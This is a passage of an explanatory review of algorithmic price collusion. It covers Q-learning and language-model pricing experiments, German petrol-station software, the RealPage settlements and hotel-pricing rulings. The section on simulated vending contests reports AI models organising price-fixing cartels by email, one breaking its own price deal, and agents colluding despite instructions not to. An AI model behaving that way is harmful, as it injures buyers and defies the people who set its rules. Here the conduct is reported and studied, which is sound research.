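- When they forced a firm to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 94% of pairs, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had reported the same reaction earlier.
- In 89% of pairs, play ended in the same final pattern from all 225 possible starting states, so prices would return after any disturbance.
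- When algorithms from different pairs played each other, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.
- When they faced a grim-trigger opponent that began by cooperating, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods and set off permanent punishment.

Some of these tests provide stronger evidence than others. A punishment rule can respond to any departure from the usual price, including an increase, and strategies that depend on a particular partner can still be in equilibrium with that partner. Calvano and colleagues had already found that 92% of sessions returned to cooperation from every starting state, which they interpreted as a learned ability to restart it.

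The fourth test addresses more directly whether the algorithms understand threats. But most of them had probably rarely played against an opponent that never forgives, so the result may only show that they cannot handle unfamiliar rivals.

For each algorithm, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable strategy against its partner's fixed strategy, including plans with several price cuts. On average, this strategy earned 17.5% more than the one the algorithm had learned. Both algorithms were already using their most profitable strategy in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The learned responses therefore deterred a single undercut followed by a return to normal, but not a longer and better-planned deviation.

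Calvano and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the setting they studied most closely, about half of the sessions were in equilibrium, and algorithms lost only 0.2% on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that this calculation covered only one-step changes. That is uncertain, because Calvano and colleagues say they compared strategies with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which would normally include longer plans.

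Training also differed, as the new study stopped after two million steps and periodically restarted play from random prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best response still earned 10.4% more. Five pairs are too few to be conclusive, but a larger set trained the same way could be.

Even a confirmed gain of 10% or more would not guarantee that prices fall, because the calculation assumes that a seller knows its rival's complete strategy and that the rival has stopped learning. A real seller would have to find the profitable plan through costly experiments, and its rival might adapt in the meantime.

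### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) shows that two sellers can reach high prices even when neither uses threats and both pursue their own profit sensibly. High prices without the threat of punishment are therefore not always the result of failed learning, so better algorithms may not bring them down.

In the model, one seller first adopts a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then chooses a pricing policy that does well against that algorithm.

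Suppose two sellers have no costs, customers will pay up to $10, and all of them buy from the cheaper seller. If the second seller always charged the same price, the first would learn to undercut it. The second seller therefore picks its price at random, never going below $3.68. For any price p from $3.68 to just under $10, it charges more than p with probability 3.68/p. It charges exactly $10 in 36.8% of periods.

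At any price p below $10, the first seller then earns an average of p × 3.68/p = $3.68 per customer, so it gains nothing by charging less. A tiny adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just under $10 its best choice. At that price, it sells only when the second seller charges $10, and it earns $3.68 per customer on average. The second seller makes the other sales and earns the same average. Customers pay $7.36 on average, although competition would have driven the price to zero.

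The second seller draws its price from the same probabilities whatever the first does, so it cannot punish the first. The first learns which price earns the most. But the second has a reason not to undercut more often, because the first would adapt and prices would fall. The prospect of this slow adjustment discourages undercutting somewhat, as a threat would, although neither seller has a rule for retaliation.

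Differences in speed can have a similar effect. Klein describes a model by Brown and MacKay in which sellers choose to update their prices at different frequencies. If a fast seller automatically responds to a slow one's price changes, the slow seller knows that a price cut will win customers only briefly, so it keeps its price higher.

Recent theory also allows for both explanations of Q-learning's high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learners learn to charge a high price in every state, without punishment, and others under which they learn a grim trigger. Which strategy they learn depends on their estimates when learning ends.

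Strategies without punishment may even transfer more easily to new rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which ordinary Q-learners returned to competitive prices on average when they met rivals from other training sessions. High prices survived the change of rival when each algorithm could see only its own last price and so could not respond directly to a rival's cut. Changing which algorithms compete with each other would therefore break up some forms of tacit collusion, but not necessarily this one.

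*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a way to identify faulty algorithms and collusive strategies by checking sellers' behaviour for regret. In the example with random prices, the second seller would have high regret, since it could have earned almost $10 per customer by always charging slightly less than its rival's actual prices. But the test requires knowing the sellers' costs. If an auditor overestimates them, high prices can look competitive.

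## Pricing experiments with language-model agents

Q-learners learn very slowly, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that they would collude in practice. A language model starts with some knowledge of markets, because its training text covers prices, competitors and price wars. Researchers have therefore repeated the pricing experiments with language models in place of Q-learners.

### How the experiments work

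Most of these experiments reuse the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, where each unit costs 1 to supply. The share of customers who buy from seller i at price p<sub>i</sub> is

q<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>(2 − p<sub>i</sub>)/0.25</sup> / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>(2 − p<sub>j</sub>)/0.25</sup>).

The sum covers all sellers, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing.

In each round, a program sends every seller's model a prompt. The prompt contains the unit cost, a table of recent rounds, the model's notes from the previous round, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The table usually lists everyone's prices but only the seller's own sales and profit. The notes give the model some continuity between rounds. The prompt does not include the demand formula or suggest cooperating with rivals. The model replies with a price and new notes.

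The researchers compare the prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The mark-up over cost is then 0.25/(1 − q), where q is each seller's share of customers. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, and its mark-up is 0.25 divided by the share of customers who buy nothing. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

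### Small changes in the prompt

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which two sellers used GPT-4, a model from 2023. The experiment compared two prompts, each over 21 runs of 300 rounds. Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated this and warned against actions that undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and mentioned that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more.

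Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the second prompt, they averaged 1.69, about 15% above that level, and the sellers captured a little over half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. The first prompt led to significantly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents with the first prompt also confirmed that lower prices sell more, so the wording changed their emphasis rather than their knowledge of how prices affect sales.

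When agents with the two different prompts competed against each other, the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. A firm that chooses the wording that leads to the highest prices may therefore earn less than a rival that uses different wording.

Fish and colleagues also changed the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, impatience makes collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and again found prices above the competitive level.

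### Fear of price wars

The agents' plans offer some evidence of why they kept prices high. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. On average, this raised the agent's next price by 0.039, while using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered it by 0.038.

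The opposite signs suggest that the content of the sentences mattered, not only the erased notes. But 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so one such sentence accounts for little of the overall increase.

Fish and colleagues also measured how agents reacted to each other's prices, and interpreted the reactions as a scheme of rewards and punishments. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by about 0.01 in the round after its rival's price dropped by 0.10. The estimates imply that this reduction would grow to about 0.02 if the rival kept its price low. The reaction was even weaker with the second prompt.

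Undercutting would still be profitable after such a mild reaction. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, one permanently cuts its price to 1.70, and the other follows only to 1.78. The first seller's profit rises by about 6%. The agents may react more strongly to larger cuts than this average suggests. Still, they seem to have kept prices high more because they expected a price war than because rivals actually retaliated.

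### Unequal patience and unequal information

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the sellers differ. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran each condition ten times. Each run lasted up to 1,000 rounds, but ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

Two patient sellers, whose prompts gave a discount factor of 0.95, took 195 rounds on average to settle on a price of 1.80, which was 22% above the competitive level. Two sellers with a discount factor of zero, which makes only current profit count, settled at the competitive price. The explicit number therefore affected prices, while the vaguer wording used by Fish and colleagues did not, although the models also differed.

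| Two sellers | Average price | Increase over competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Model with 32 billion parameters, model with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model, Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model, Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

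The two pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so their figures are averages of the lower price in the final round.

When one seller was more patient than the other, prices rose only half as much. The short-sighted seller had no reason to avoid a price war, and the patient one could not keep its own price at 1.80 without losing customers. In one typical run, they charged about 1.60 and 1.65.

For unequal information, Keppo and colleagues extended the usual condition for sustaining high prices. Let C be a seller's profit per round when both keep prices high, N its competitive profit, D its profit in a round when it undercuts, and ρ the chance that its rival notices the cut. The seller keeps its price high only if its discount factor is at least

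(D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

This threshold approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero. But with the demand in the experiment and a discount factor of 0.95, a 4% chance of detection would be enough to sustain the monopoly price. The formula therefore predicts difficulty sustaining that price only if one seller almost never detects its rival's cuts.

The less informed seller in the experiment could have inferred its rival's price cuts from its own sales. Demand had no random shocks, so if a seller kept its price fixed and its sales fell, its rival must have charged less. In one typical run, the less informed seller did not act on this information and stayed at 1.60 while its rival kept undercutting it and settled at 1.55. A more capable model might act on it, in which case restricting access to rivals' prices would protect buyers less than this result suggests.

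### Different models and algorithms

Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly affected the price, but the pair took 458 rounds to settle, more than twice as long as two models of equal size. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the larger model kept its price fairly steady while the smaller one tried different prices and eventually followed. The larger model then charged 1.75 and the smaller one 1.80, which would give the larger about 15% more profit.

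Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in sophistication can stabilise collusion by creating a leader and a follower. But they tested only one pair of model sizes, and on average prices were no higher and settled no faster than with models of equal size. These results support only the weaker conclusion that this difference in size did not prevent high prices.

They attribute the failure of the pairs with a Q-learner to incompatible algorithms. But they had trained each Q-learner against another Q-learner before pairing it with the language model. Trained Q-learners also lose most of their high prices when paired with unfamiliar Q-learners, so the change of partner may explain the result just as well as the difference in algorithms.

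Keppo and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Prices averaged 2.31 with two patient sellers, 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal information, so differences between sellers again lowered prices. But 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that the sellers lost many customers. If both charged 2.31, they would capture only about 14% of the extra profit that a monopoly brings, compared with about 96% at 2.00. Unequal patience therefore helped buyers and probably helped the sellers too.

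### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that the price increase shrinks to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. However, they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column of the next table instead uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the mark-up rule above.

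| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Reported increase | Increase over the matching competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price on average. Prices fell with a fourth and a fifth seller, but even with five they stayed well above the competitive level. The price reported for five sellers is the lowest of their five prices in the final round, so the average buyer paid at least that much. The five sellers' prices never met the researchers' test for having settled, but that test is harder to pass with five prices than with two because all of them have to stay close together.

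### Models from four companies

Real competitors may buy pricing software built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, placed four sellers in the same market and varied which models they used. Lee chose each company's cheapest model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano), set reasoning to the minimum, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. In the table, a profit gain of 0% is the competitive level, where the price is 1.33, and 100% is the monopoly level, where the price is 2.05.

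| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, so buyers did not benefit. An auditor who looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

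Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. The average gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets with one seller of each model came close to competition, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level. The evidence on particular combinations is weaker, because most of the differences lose statistical significance after correction for the number of combinations tested.

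Opening prices explain part of the pattern. Gemini sellers always began at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. They lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped adjusting them. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%.

High prices in these markets seem to depend more on inertia than on punishment. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at 2.05 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00 and the sellers earned less than half the competitive profit, although they described the situation in their notes as stable cooperation. Their behavior resembles the failed learning found among some Q-learners.

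In markets shared with Gemini sellers, DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average, six cents less than the Gemini sellers, and their profit gain was 87%, compared with Gemini's 59%. This small undercutting moved profit from Gemini sellers to DeepSeek sellers without making the market competitive.

### Instructions not to collude

In another test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion but didn't explain how. The price charged by two patient sellers dropped from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, sellers earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so a firm would have good reason to remove the instruction.

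Other experiments suggest that instructions are less dependable. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15 scenarios several times each, including competition between sellers. The sellers could drift into tacit collusion and keep prices high even without a channel for coordination. Across the scenarios in which agents exploited their incentives, warnings were often not enough to stop them from colluding or behaving unfairly when they benefited from it and nothing in the environment enforced the rule.

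### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by leaving parts of a market to each other. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms, run by GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, chose how much to produce of two goods. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The firms exchanged no messages, but each withdrew from the good its rival made more cheaply.

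Firms can specialise in this way without colluding. Suppose a good sells for 100 minus the total quantity produced, and one firm's unit cost is 20 while the other's is 40. If they compete, the firms make about 33 and 13 units, and the price is about 53. If the high-cost firm withdraws, its rival makes 40 units and the price rises to 60. The withdrawing firm gives up a profit of about 178 on this good, but gains about 489 if its rival leaves the other good in return. If the high-cost firm's unit cost were 60 or more, it would withdraw without any exchange because it could not make a profit. To identify collusion, a researcher has to check whether each firm gave up sales that would have been profitable.

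Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replicated this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee's summary, pairs with different models colluded about as much as pairs with the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but external enforcement did.

### Agreements by email

In all the experiments so far, sellers could influence one another only through prices or quantities. Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, also lets them write to each other, so they can agree openly on a price. It extends the test described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and manages stock, prices and suppliers. In Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

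In a simulated business contest against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 organised what it called a price cartel, according to the business magazine Inc. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in a later contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 turned down a chance to collude, and *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that colluding was risky and probably against the rules.

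Three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, competed in a simulated vending contest reported in August 2026. They emailed one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this figure does not show how much came from coordination.

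These are attempts at explicit price fixing, not tacit collusion, because sellers can message each other to propose a price instead of finding one through trial and error. They can still gain by undercutting each other, as GPT-5.6 Sol's broken proposal shows. The number of cartels formed is therefore a poor measure of how far prices rose or how long they stayed high. The models were also told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, a stronger push than most firms would give a pricing tool.

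### From simulated markets to real ones

Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Lee all used the same demand formula with the same basic values. The agreement among their results is therefore evidence that the findings hold across models and prompts, but not that they hold in other kinds of market. The models' training data may even have included descriptions of this market. Fish and colleagues raise the related possibility that models could learn collusive pricing from published antitrust cases and research papers.

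The simulated sellers could also see their rivals' prices in almost every condition. Fish and colleagues still found high prices when they added random changes in demand, but the agents could still see a rival's price cut directly. These changes were also small. At the monopoly price, they moved a seller's sales by only about 5%, while a rival's cut from the monopoly to the competitive price would reduce them by about 65%. The experiment does not show what happens in markets where sellers give private discounts, as many suppliers to businesses do.

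Sellers had equal, constant costs in all three studies. A real shop's wholesale prices change, so when a rival charges less, the shop cannot be sure whether the rival is undercutting it or has found a cheaper supplier. No new sellers entered the market either. Among Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, a seller that came and went at random reduced the profit gain, but none of the three studies ran a similar test with language models.

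The experiments simulated buyers with a formula, but real buyers can search elsewhere, delay a purchase or use shopping agents. Shopping agents might not help them, since Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit such agents' biases.

Speed is a smaller obstacle for language models than it was for Q-learners. If prices changed every hour, 195 rounds would take about eight days. But Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, so they could not observe later changes. Lee did not use such a rule because a pilot showed it would miss some late price shifts. Companies also replace their models every few months, and a new model may start at a different price or react differently to a price cut.

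Some of these simplifications exaggerate the risk, and others understate it. Visible prices and constant costs make high prices easier to sustain. But the simulated sellers had to discover demand from scratch, while real firms have years of sales data. Most of the simulated sellers also could not send messages, although human managers and some agents can. Managers can overrule their software, and they would probably step in if a price of 3.00 drove most customers away, but they would have little reason to lower a profitable price close to the monopoly level.

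## Pricing software in real markets and under competition law

The most detailed evidence on how pricing software affects real markets comes from German petrol stations, where self-learning programs became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change immediately to a public authority, which passes the data to apps and websites. A station's program can therefore track rivals' prices almost continuously, as the sellers in most of the simulations could.

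### How the researchers identified adopters

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no record of which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in the stations' behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in an article with the same title. For each station, the team looked for the week when each of four measures changed most sharply: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes fell in the summer of 2017.

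Before the software arrived, adopters were already in denser areas and had more competitors than other stations, so a simple comparison could confuse the effect of the software with that of the location. To avoid this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that influences whether a station adopts but does not otherwise affect its profit. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted. If a brand's headquarters subsidises the software, a station is more likely to adopt it whatever the local conditions.

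By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its wholesale cost and taxes, by about 15%. In an earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found almost no effect when they compared stations without using the instrument. The result therefore relies on the assumption that brands promoting the software did not make other changes that raised margins at the same time. Shell, for example, had introduced a price-matching policy in 2015, but the result held when the researchers left out every market with a Shell station.

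### Stations with and without local rivals

Software can raise margins without weakening competition, for instance by predicting demand better. Better predictions should also help a station with no rival nearby, so the researchers compared stations that were alone in their postcode area with stations that had competitors there. They also looked at areas with exactly two stations. The table shows the draft's estimates in euro cents per litre, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the draft's standard errors. The average margin without the software was about 8.3 cents.

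| Situation | Change in margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Station without local rivals adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Station with local rivals adopts | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| One of two local stations adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Both local stations adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

The first two rows don't clearly show a difference between stations with and without rivals, because the estimate for stations without rivals is so imprecise that their true gain could be just as large. The contrast between one adopter and two is much clearer. When both stations adopted, margins rose by about 38% and prices by 4 cents, or roughly 3%, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. When only one adopted, neither margins nor prices changed significantly.

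The draft used three measures of behaviour instead of four and classed about 30% of stations as adopters. The final version has similar results. In markets with two or three stations, margins increased by almost 40% if every station adopted pricing software.

The effect took about a year to appear. In the draft, margins in areas where both stations had adopted the software were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last figure is significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues argue that this delay fits algorithms that gradually learn to avoid competition. If the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete, margins would have been high at the start and might have fallen later.

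After both stations had adopted pricing software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but they did not become quicker to follow price increases. The station that usually charged more had undercut its rival on about three days a month before adoption but almost never did afterward, presumably because a cut gains little when the rival matches it immediately.

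### What the petrol study leaves open

The finding for pairs of adopters is based on a small sample. Of nearly 1,300 areas with two stations, only about 100 had two adopters by the end of 2018, and fewer had a full year of data after the second adoption. The researchers may also have misclassified some stations as adopters, since a station that reacts to a rival's new software can look as if it had bought software itself. But they found 390 areas with a single adopter, which suggests this mistake was uncommon.

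More importantly, the researchers could not see the software. Two stations in the same town may have bought different programs that each learned from public prices, or the same program from a vendor that used both stations' data. Either case could produce the pattern in the table, but only the first would be tacit collusion between independent agents. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to tell the two cases apart. They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software firm.

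The year-long delay has other possible explanations. Vendors may have improved their products, or managers may have become more willing to leave the software alone. The vendors say most customers let it run without human intervention, but the study could not check this.

Slowing price changes might not help drivers. Germany has since limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, to make prices easier to follow. The research institutes DICE, in Düsseldorf, and ZEW compared about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change and found that profit margins rose significantly, particularly on petrol. The comparison covered a short period and did not single out stations with pricing software, so it is weak evidence about algorithms.

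### Evidence from other markets

In a study of repricing programs used by online shops, Musolff found Edgeworth cycles like those in Klein's simulation. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) describes how these programs raise prices to get competitors to raise theirs, which weakens competition.

But the same paper finds signs that prices may be lower where algorithms set both prices and advertising bids, at least when it is hard for customers to search. Sellers on shopping platforms bid for advertising space and pass some of that cost on to buyers. If their algorithms settle on low bids as well as high prices, the savings on advertising can outweigh the effect of weaker price competition, and a regulator who looked only at the pricing algorithm would miss these savings.

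People can also weaken the effect by ignoring the software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and, in some versions, could override it. The algorithm tended to raise prices when every firm used it, but selective use and human control reduced the increase and sometimes reversed it. The effect of pricing software in a real market therefore depends partly on how often firms accept its recommendations.

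### A shared vendor and pooled data

Competitors can also give their private data to one company whose software recommends prices to all of them. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke, with the software company as the hub and each customer as a spoke. The usual charge is that the customers have also agreed with each other, and lawyers call that agreement the rim.

Private data exposes secret discounts. If a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 a month and offers the first month free on a one-year lease, the real rent averages $1,833 a month, but a rival that reads the advertisement sees $2,000. Software that receives signed leases from both landlords can use the real figure. Pooled data can therefore make undercutting as visible as it was in the simulated markets, even if no landlord sees another's lease.

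RealPage, a company in Texas, supplies such software to landlords across the United States. *New limits for a rent algorithm* (2025) reports that the software gave landlords daily rent recommendations for their available flats, but landlords did not have to follow them. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) distinguishes training, when RealPage analyses past data to build models of supply and demand, from runtime, when the software applies these models to recommend a price for a particular flat. Data from competing landlords could enter at either stage.

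The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. It alleged that they had shared sensitive information and used it to align rents. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it also alleged that the software had features that restrained price cuts and that RealPage hosted meetings where competitors exchanged information. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the areas around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. Coordination across a share that large could affect the whole local market.

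### The RealPage settlements

RealPage and the department announced a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it accepted limits on its software:

- At runtime, it may not use non-public data from competing properties, with limited exceptions.
- In training, it may use such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force.
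- Its models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competing users.

National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* adds that RealPage must stop surveying landlords for sensitive data and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement does not require rents to fall, and the software may still use public rents and each landlord's own records. Even without the pooled data, the software could learn that price cuts are unprofitable if it is as capable as the petrol stations' software seems to be.

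Renters brought a separate class action against RealPage and about 50 property companies. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, and renters can claim until 29 January 2027. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right, according to the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026). Some landlords have also settled with state and city governments, including two that settled with the District of Columbia for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

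### How much did rents rise?

Neither side's account settles this. The news organisation ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation led to the lawsuits, reports that prosecutors cited a landlord that raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Without a comparison with similar buildings, nobody can tell how much rents would have risen without the software. RealPage's lawyer says the company's use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

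In a 2024 study, Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared American rental buildings that used pricing software with those that did not. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns. This is what one would expect from better forecasts, and it partly supports RealPage's claim. But a model in which users of the same software coordinated fitted the rents better than one in which each building maximised its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 to the monthly rent of an affected flat.

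In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of about $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for 2023 alone. Both estimates depend on a model of how renters choose between buildings, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the effect is. The class settlement covers seven years and is less than a tenth of the council's estimate for one year, but it is a poor measure of the harm because it also reflects the renters' risk of losing in court.

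### Why tacit collusion is usually lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Two shops violate it if they agree to charge $10, but not if each sees the other charging $10 and decides not to undercut, even though customers pay the same price in both cases. Courts call the second case conscious parallelism. Tacit collusion, which involves no agreement, is easy to confuse with what the law calls a "tacit agreement", which is an agreement that nobody put into words.

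One reason for the rule is that a court cannot sensibly order a shop to ignore the prices across the street, though it can order competitors to stop talking to each other. Another, according to Clark and Ershov, is that it is hard to be certain that high prices result from collusion, and when people set prices, their strategy is hidden in their heads.

### Two rulings on the same hotel software

*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* was the first case about pricing algorithms to reach a federal appeals court. Guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that used the same software, GuestRev, claiming it had raised room prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case in August 2025. According to its opinion, the hotels had adopted the software independently over about ten years. The guests did not allege that the vendor used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and they had dropped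 their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves.

The court reasoned that a hotel is competing when it seeks advice on how to maximise its profit, even if its rivals pay the same firm for advice. The vendor's boast that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations did not change the court's conclusion. In March 2026 the guests asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (Brenner 2026, *From The Strip To SCOTUS*).

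On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit, which includes New Jersey and Pennsylvania, allowed a similar lawsuit to proceed. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, guests sued Atlantic City casino hotels that used the same pricing software. These guests did allege that the software combined the hotels' current, non-public prices and occupancy figures. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* describes other allegations that supported an inference of agreement. The guests alleged that hotels needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, and that the software scored hotels on how often they used the override. They also alleged that room rates rose in parallel while occupancy fell, which would make little sense for a hotel that expected its rivals to undercut it.

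The two rulings may be compatible, although Mondaq's *Room Rate Roulette* calls them an arguable split between the courts. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if the software shared confidential data among the hotels. Both cases concern the same product, so the different outcomes may owe more to what the guests alleged than to how the software works. The Third Circuit made no finding on how it works, so the guests still have to prove their claims.

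American competition agencies have taken a broader view than the Ninth Circuit. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), the agencies argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. They also argued that signing up with a common vendor can amount to accepting an invitation to act together. Even under this view, liability requires a common vendor or some other invitation, which independent agents would not have.

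### Which rules would reach independent agents

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for pricing algorithms, but most of these rules deal with tools that sellers share. The table shows how the main rules apply to agents that belong to competing sellers, never share data and learn to keep prices high.

| Rule | Main target | Would it reach these agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements that restrain trade | No, unless their owners agreed |
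| RealPage settlement | One vendor's use of landlords' non-public data | No |
| California's AB 325 | Shared algorithms used in a conspiracy or with coercion | No |
| New York's rent law | Software that combines landlords' data to recommend terms | Not if each uses only its owner's data |
| EU and UK competition law | Agreements and concerted practices | No, without some contact or common plan |

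California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, confidential or not, to influence prices. Two shops that use the same language model to read each other's public prices might therefore meet the definition. But they would break the law only if they used it as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerced another firm into adopting the recommended price. The law also makes it easier for plaintiffs who suspect an agreement to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Independent pricing decisions still don't count as an agreement.

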